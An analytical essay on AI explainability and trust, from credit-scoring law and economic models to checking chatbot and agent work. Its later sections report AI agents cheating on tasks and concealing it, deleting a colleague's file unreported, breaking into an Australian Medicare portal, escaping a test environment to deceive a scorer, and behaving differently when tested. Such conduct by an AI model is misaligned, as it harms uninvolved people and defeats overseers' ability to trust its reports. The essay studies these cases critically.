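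So the distinction between health and other fields is only a rough guide. It is more useful to ask whether the affected person can contest the decision, change her conduct or detect unfair treatment. A refused borrower may be able to correct an old income figure, pay off a debt before she applies again, and complain that the bank treats people like her worse than others. This suggests the public would judge credit decisions more like the jurors judged recruitment than like they judged stroke care, although neither study asked about loans.

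Being able to contest a decision also changes how models compare on accuracy. Suppose an explainable credit model wrongly refuses 6 applicants in 100 and an opaque one wrongly refuses 4. If half of those 6 can use the explanation to get the decision reversed, only 3 remain wrongly refused, compared with 4 under the opaque model if nobody can challenge it effectively. The explainable model does better as long as applicants get more than a third of its wrong refusals reversed. That may be a lot to expect, because many people will not complain. In an emergency stroke diagnosis there is no time to complain, so the more accurate system keeps its advantage.

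Some jurors may also have voted as they did because they didn't believe the accuracy figures. One doubted that AI could predict something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend, and another thought accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were so subjective. A juror who thinks this way doesn't believe the opaque system is more accurate, so in her view choosing an explanation doesn't mean giving up accuracy.

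Both projects recorded what people said they would choose, and the choices had no consequences for the participants. In practice, people can care more or less about explanations than they say. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided the recommendations of a joke recommender that seemed opaque, even when they knew it was more accurate than humans. But in Chan's loan experiment, fewer than half of the participants looked at an explanation when they could. Nussberger and colleagues suggest observing which diagnostic program patients choose when a health service offers one that is much better than doctors but opaque and another that is slightly better than doctors and explainable.

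### Whether the trade-off exists

Cynthia Rudin denies that people usually have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Her 2019 paper urges developers to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use interpretable ones, which are simple enough for people to follow. According to *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022), she calls the trade-off a "myth" with no real data behind it. She argues that when the data are structured and the features meaningful, complex models such as deep neural networks are often no more accurate than much simpler ones. Simple models include logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and decision lists, which are short series of if-then rules.

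Credit applications are data of this kind, since each entry, such as income or existing debt, means something by itself. Rudin's objection is much stronger for credit scoring than for reading brain scans, because a single pixel of a scan has no meaning alone. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 25 studies that found deep learning as good as health professionals at diagnosing disease from scans and tissue samples.

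Later work on public attitudes treats the trade-off as varying from case to case. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that relatively simple models can match complex ones on some medical problems, and suggest that developers could show users the results of both. Nussberger and colleagues say that explainability sometimes reduces accuracy, but not always. These findings support Rudin's claim that the trade-off is not a general law, but neither team compared any models itself, so the papers don't show how often a simple model is good enough.

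A bank can use its own loans to test whether an opaque model is more accurate than a simple one. Suppose it runs both on the same 10,000 old loans. The opaque model is wrong on 500 and the simple one on 530, and both are wrong on 300 of them. That leaves 200 loans on which only the opaque model is wrong and 230 on which only the simple one is. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six, so the test is weak evidence that the opaque model is better. Even if the difference is real, the simple model makes only three more errors per 1,000 loans. At £10,000 per error, the opaque model would save the bank £30 per loan on average, and the bank would have to decide whether being able to follow the model is worth that much.

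An interpretable model also lets people see how it actually reaches its predictions, whereas a tool such as LIME explains a simplified approximation of the model. But people don't necessarily use this information well. In the experiment on apartment prices, participants who could see the whole formula were worse at correcting its biggest mistake than those who could not.

### Why owners may explain too little

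Even if a simple model is just as accurate, its owner may not explain its decisions to the people they affect. The earlier lending example showed that a bank may refuse to pay for explanations even when they are worth their cost to the bank and the applicant combined. The bank has a further reason to withhold explanations that help applicants challenge refusals, because it has to pay staff to review each challenge and may face a legal claim.

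Competition may not solve this problem, because the people being scored are often not the scoring company's customers. A credit agency sells its scores to lenders and phone companies, so someone with a bad score can't punish the agency by taking her business elsewhere.

Owners can also exaggerate how opaque their systems are. Nussberger and colleagues recall that when administrators at Stanford got Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". It was actually a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Anyone who accepts that accuracy sometimes requires opacity should therefore ask the owner to show that it does for the system in question.

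### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives affected people rights that don't depend on the owner's calculation. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, she must still be able to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

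The word "entirely" could have excluded most credit scores from these rules, because the agency that calculates a score usually leaves the decision to a lender. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed that gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that producing a score counts as automated decision-making if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A score that a loan officer gives only a little weight would presumably still fall outside the rule.

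In 2021 it was also uncertain whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues pointed out that legislators had removed it from the binding articles and left it only in the preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it claimed that anything further was a trade secret. The score it disclosed to her even indicated that her credit was very good.

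The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result in their own case. The main purpose is to let them contest the decision, so the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complicated the system is. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

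This last kind of explanation is a counterfactual, such as "You would have got the contract if your income had been €200 a month higher." It suits a person who wants to change her circumstances, and it may help her contest a decision based on the wrong income. It is much less useful for detecting unfair treatment. Suppose a system requires an income of €2,000 in one district and €2,400 in another. An applicant from the second district with €2,200 would be told clearly and correctly that she was €200 short, but she would not learn that the threshold is lower in the first district. Discovering that requires comparing many applicants, which a regulator can do much more easily than she can.

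The requirement to describe what the company actually applied may also be a problem for owners of opaque models, because tools such as LIME can give the wrong reasons. The Court did not rule on such tools, but a company that uses one would be wise to test its counterfactuals by changing the data and rerunning the real model, which it can do without understanding how the model works.

The Court ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This lets an expert examine material that would mean little to the applicant and might be valuable to a competitor. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access.

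CK won in an Austrian court in October 2019, then waited more than five years to learn what explanation the agency owed her. Hardly anyone would go through this for a phone contract. Enforcing the right can take more time and money than it is worth to any one person, even when thousands would benefit, so enforcement depends largely on whether authorities and campaign groups bring cases for them.

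### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. Systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The affected person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For credit, it therefore matters most to applicants whose loan officer used a score without relying on it heavily.

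The start date for Article 86 is unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2, 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. In July 2026, however, the EU amended the Act, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until December 2, 2027 for systems such as credit scoring.

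Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Until then, it would be risky for an applicant to rely on Article 86 or for a bank to ignore it. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions still apply in the meantime.

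### Notices of reasons in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing loans long before neural networks became a concern. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires those reasons to be specific, whether or not the lender used AI. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit agencies to list the key factors that lowered a person's score. Mohammadi and colleagues report that these duties have pushed agencies such as Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce clearer "reason codes".

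A reason code such as "income too low" tells an applicant less than the counterfactual the European court had in mind, because she doesn't learn how much more she would need to earn. But to get one, she doesn't have to show that a computer made the decision. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, the objection that humans aren't very good at explaining their decisions either. That objection doesn't apply to the American rule, because lenders have to give reasons for human decisions too, so the law doesn't hold machines to a higher standard.

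### The economic argument against full explanations

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that a law requiring companies to explain everything could leave customers worse off. They model two competing firms that sell an AI-based product such as a loan. A customer's benefit from buying it is

*V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|*

Here *V* is the basic value of the product, *q* its quality, *θ* how much the customer cares about quality, and *p* the price. The last term is the customer's loss from an explanation that doesn't suit her, which depends on the distance between the kind of explanation she needs, *x*, and the kind the firm offers, *e*, and on how much the mismatch matters, *t*. The amount of explanation, *ξ*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). As *ξ* rises, the mismatch matters less.

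The danger in the model comes from price competition. If two firms offer the same quality but different kinds of explanation, each suits some customers better and can charge them more. Fuller explanations make the firms more alike. In the simplest case, with the firms at opposite ends of the range of explanations, both charge *t*(1 − *ξ*). If *t* is £100, the price falls from £100 with no explanation to £10 when *ξ* is 0.9, and to zero with a full explanation. The firms then can't recover what they spent on quality, and Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that they would leave the market, which would leave customers without the product.

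Until that point, customers gain from lower prices and better explanations, and under the paper's own formulas total welfare (customers' benefits plus firms' profits) rises with *ξ*. The conclusion about full explanations is also doubtful under the model's own assumptions. If both firms explain everything, *ξ* is 1 and the last term vanishes for every customer, so *t* can't affect what anyone buys. Yet the paper finds that full explanations are unworkable only when *t* multiplied by the cost of quality is large enough. One firm could instead sell high quality at a high price while the other sold a basic product cheaply, and under the paper's formulas for such a market, both firms make a profit whatever the value of *t*.

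The model's assumptions also limit how well it applies to credit. In the model, explanations cost nothing to produce and never reduce accuracy, an assumption that Mohammadi and colleagues base on Rudin. Customers don't use explanations to game the system. Most importantly, every customer buys exactly one product, so the model leaves out people who are refused credit, who most need an explanation. Customers value explanations as they would a better design, and nobody uses one to correct an error or reverse a decision.

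The findings are also more favorable to regulation than the paper's title suggests. In the main model, requiring both firms to explain generally produces at least as much total welfare as letting each decide whether to meet an official standard. If customers care little about explanations, the requirement adds nothing. An unregulated market sometimes does better in a simplified version where firms have little freedom over price and quality. Mohammadi and colleagues think lending may resemble this version. But in the main model, when firms offering different kinds of explanation are left to choose, they hold back some information even though providing it costs them nothing. This supports the concern that owners left to themselves will explain too little.

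Mohammadi and colleagues point out that partial explanations can serve some applicants worse than others. They describe a decision tree, a model that sorts loan applications through a series of questions. Some applicants fail after two questions, so two factors fully explain their refusals, while others fail only after five or six. If a law required lenders to name just two factors, the first group would get a complete explanation and the second group only part of one. Applicants with complicated cases would then have the least complete explanations to use when contesting their refusals.

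## Chatbots and AI agents: accepting work without checking it

A credit-scoring system does the same task for every applicant, so a bank can compare its scores with repayments and learn how often it is wrong. Someone who uses a chatbot may ask it to translate a letter, summarise a contract and write a short program in one afternoon. The chatbot may be right almost every time on one of these tasks and often wrong on another, so the user can learn very little about how well it summarises contracts from 50 good translations. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web, running programs and changing files. Its user has to worry about what it does along the way as well as the result.

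A chatbot will explain any answer on request, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the chatbot reached the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path approximates the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

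That explanation misdescribes the model, but a reader can still use it to check that 95 is right. It is much less useful for judging whether the system did the work honestly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72 per cent of cheating episodes came with an explicit written rationale, which suggests that models often present cheating as legitimate problem-solving.

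Checking a chatbot's work can take nearly as long as doing the work yourself. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to summarise a contract and 45 minutes to check a chatbot's summary against it. If one summary in five is wrong and she then has to start again, the job takes her an average of 45 + 0.2 × 60 = 57 minutes. Delegating therefore saves her an average of three minutes if she checks the summary, compared with an hour if she accepts it unchecked.

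### How often people open the sources

Chatbots and search engines often list sources for an answer. Earlier experiments suggest that sources help people reject wrong answers, but people have to open them first. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the page. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1 per cent of visits to these pages.

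*Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier Pew Research Center account of the same data, reports that 88 per cent of the summaries cited at least three sources, so people usually had several they could open. People clicked on ordinary search results in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they were less careful, because people usually open an ordinary result to find the answer, and the summary may already have given it to them.

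Ignoring the sources makes sense when someone wants to know an actor's age, but less so when a parent asks about a baby's fever. Chapekis and colleagues cite research that found AI Overviews on 84 per cent of result pages about baby care and pregnancy, often without medical warnings. The 1 per cent figure is an average over all subjects, so it doesn't show whether people check more when a wrong answer could hurt someone.

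A small experiment suggests that people seldom check a chatbot's references, even when they have a reason to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The click rate on references was highest for ChatGPT, at only about 12 per cent. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with some chatbots that gave poor references.

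Better page design may not make people check sources much more often. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways for a chatbot to display its sources, including a sidebar, a footer and cards that appear under the cursor. The layout affected how people looked through the list, but in every version they opened fewer than one full source per round.

### What programmers approve

Programmers have more evidence for judging an AI's work than most users do, because they can read the generated code and run it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and three quarters said they read every line. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent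 faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date. But the trial shows that careful review can use up the time a tool saves, and that people may not notice.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 46 per cent said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent said they trusted it. Yet when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, still asked for permission before running most commands, users approved 97 per cent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

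Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it, so overreliance was about 86 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

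The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have looked less carefully than a programmer protecting her company's database would. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and some users see hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change under which an automated check now reviews commands by default instead of the user. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

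Users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39 per cent of those that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants, and users see far fewer plans than commands. Some users may have rejected a plan only because they changed their minds, but the rejections suggest that people will review an agent's work if it asks them less often and about things they understand.

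Experienced users also give agents more freedom than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions or more did so in over 40 per cent, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to watch for signs of trouble rather than approve each step. But people who had bad experiences may have given up before their 750th session, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

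A long record justifies some of this trust. By the 3/*n* rule, 750 sessions without a serious accident support an accident rate below 0.4 per cent per session, provided the user would have noticed an accident. At ten sessions a day, a rate at that limit would still mean one accident about every 25 days.

### The value of checking different models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results that let readers compare models on this point. One part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

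The table applies the earlier cost-benefit calculation to six of the models. The cheating rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker. The other figures are invented: a check catches 80 per cent of cheats, never leads the user to reject good work, and costs £20 of her time.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Value of a check if a cheat costs £200 | Value of a check if a cheat costs £10,000 |
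|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | £1.28 | £64 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | £6.56 | £328 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | £12.80 | £640 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | £29.76 | £1,488 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | £81.44 | £4,072 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | £100.48 | £5,024 |

If a cheat costs £200, the user should accept the first three models' work unchecked and check the work of the last three. If it costs £10,000, she should check every model's work. Checking is worthwhile for GPT-6.2 Astra when a cheat costs more than £3,125, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash when it costs more than about £40.

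She can often gain more by changing models than by checking. With a £200 loss, checking everything from Gemini 3.8 Flash costs her an average of about £45 per task, with £20 for the check and £25 for the cheats she misses. Using GPT-6.2 Astra without checks costs her an average of £1.60, plus any difference in price.

The published rates are too imprecise to settle every case. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, whose average was 4.1 per cent. If a cheat costs £500, checking that model's work is worth between £4.80 and £31.20, so a user can't tell whether to spend £20 on it. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a buyer has some reason to look for a second opinion.

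Test scenarios also differ from ordinary work. If every scenario offers an agent a shortcut but only one real task in ten does, the rate of cheating at work could be a tenth of the published rate. It could also be much higher. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated. On a new problem afterwards, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. A company that runs agents in teams shouldn't assume that a published rate will hold.

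Agents also go wrong in ways other than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified complaints from users. About 43 per cent involve agents doing more than the user wanted and 17 per cent involve destructive actions, while only 6 per cent involve cheating of this kind. The complaints can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well and users can't report cheating they never noticed. But they suggest that a user who relied on the cheating rate alone would set *q* too low.

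An owner can estimate how often an agent cheats on the owner's tasks by checking a random sample, provided the checkers catch every cheat. To support a rate below 1 per cent, they would need to check 300 tasks and find no cheating. At £20 a task, that would cost £6,000, which is reasonable for a company that runs thousands of similar tasks but not for someone who uses an agent twice a week.

### A breach in Australia

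The calculation so far counts only losses to the user, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent caused trouble for people who had never chosen to use it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. Researchers at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards usual in public models, to study public spending on medicine. On June 19 it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

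OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of runs, but did not tell the Australian government until September 10. It then wrote to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

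For 83 days, the Australian officials who had to investigate the breach and the patients who might have worried about their records could not have asked for an explanation, because they didn't know that anything had happened. Nobody was making a decision about them, whereas a refused loan applicant at least knows that a bank has made a decision about her.

Checking the agent's answer would not have protected them either. The spending figures could have been accurate, and comparing them with official statistics would then have revealed nothing wrong. Only a record of the agent's actions would have shown the break-in, and someone would have had to read it in time to act. A monitor that stops an agent before it enters a system without permission would have helped Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, more than any explanation of the model's reasoning.

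OpenAI had less reason to pay for such a monitor than the possible harm justified, like the bank that leaves refused applicants' losses out of its calculation. But a regulator can identify a bank's applicants in advance, whereas an agent with internet access can affect almost anyone.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, by contrast, checking can take almost no work. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the program accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a professor or an opaque model wrote it. A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means, but that usually takes far less time than following the proof.

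On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that month that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Human readers would need a very long time to check the other 400 or so.

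Once a proof has been checked, someone who needs only the result can use it without understanding the proof. An engineer, for example, may only need to know that an algorithm always finishes in time. Mathematicians usually want to understand the proof as well. The standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational (not a ratio of whole numbers) also works for 3, but not for 4, whose square root is 2. Someone who understands the proof can see which step fails for 4, which she could not learn from a certificate that the original proof is correct. The proof relies on the fact that if the square of a whole number is divisible by 2, so is the number itself. This doesn't hold for 4, which divides 2² but not 2.

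People want to understand a proof so they can reuse its method, find out which assumptions it needs, and teach it. They may also want to judge the person who submitted it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The programme committee's rules, described in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, limit each author to five submissions and require a video of an author explaining each paper. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

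The previous two editions had drawn about 800 submissions, and by November 2026 the public list for 2027 contained 1,665. A video is some evidence that at least one person can explain the work, and it helps a reviewer decide where to spend her time. But an author could read out an AI-written script. Live questions, such as what happens to the theorem without one of its assumptions, would be a better test, though a conference would struggle to ask them about 1,665 papers.

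### What developers know about the models they release

Developers need a mechanistic understanding more than anyone else, yet they release language models they only partly understand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that this is dangerous. He points out that nobody programs a model's abilities directly. They emerge in training, which might also produce a tendency to deceive people, and a developer would not notice this tendency from the model's behaviour. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with addition.

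He compares the tool he wants to an MRI scan, and has set Anthropic the goal of detecting most problems in its models this way by 2027. As evidence that this is possible, he describes an experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also mentions a commercial reason: the law bars opaque models from some uses, such as mortgage decisions that require an explanation.

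The case for relying mainly on behavioural tests resembles the argument from medicine. These tests measure what the model does, which is what people care about, and outsiders can run them without access to the model's inner workings. Gray Swan could compare 20 models on cheating in this way. Interpretability tools may miss things, so a scan that finds no sign of deception doesn't prove that there is none. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes this point in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doesn't think behavioural tests would be reliable enough by themselves either, and recommends using both.

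Language models, unlike drugs, may behave differently when they are being tested. According to MIRI, models sometimes reason explicitly about how to fool the program that grades them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that they were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

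Release decisions still rely heavily on behavioural tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes separate evaluations of the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI systems. It also covers how people might misuse those abilities and OpenAI's safeguards. Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also covers the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. A developer can measure all of this without being able to explain how the model produces an answer.

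Interpretability can make such tests more informative. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns inside the model linked to recognising a test. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its ordinary test results had therefore probably overstated its safety slightly, and the researchers could correct for this without understanding most of the model's other inner workings.
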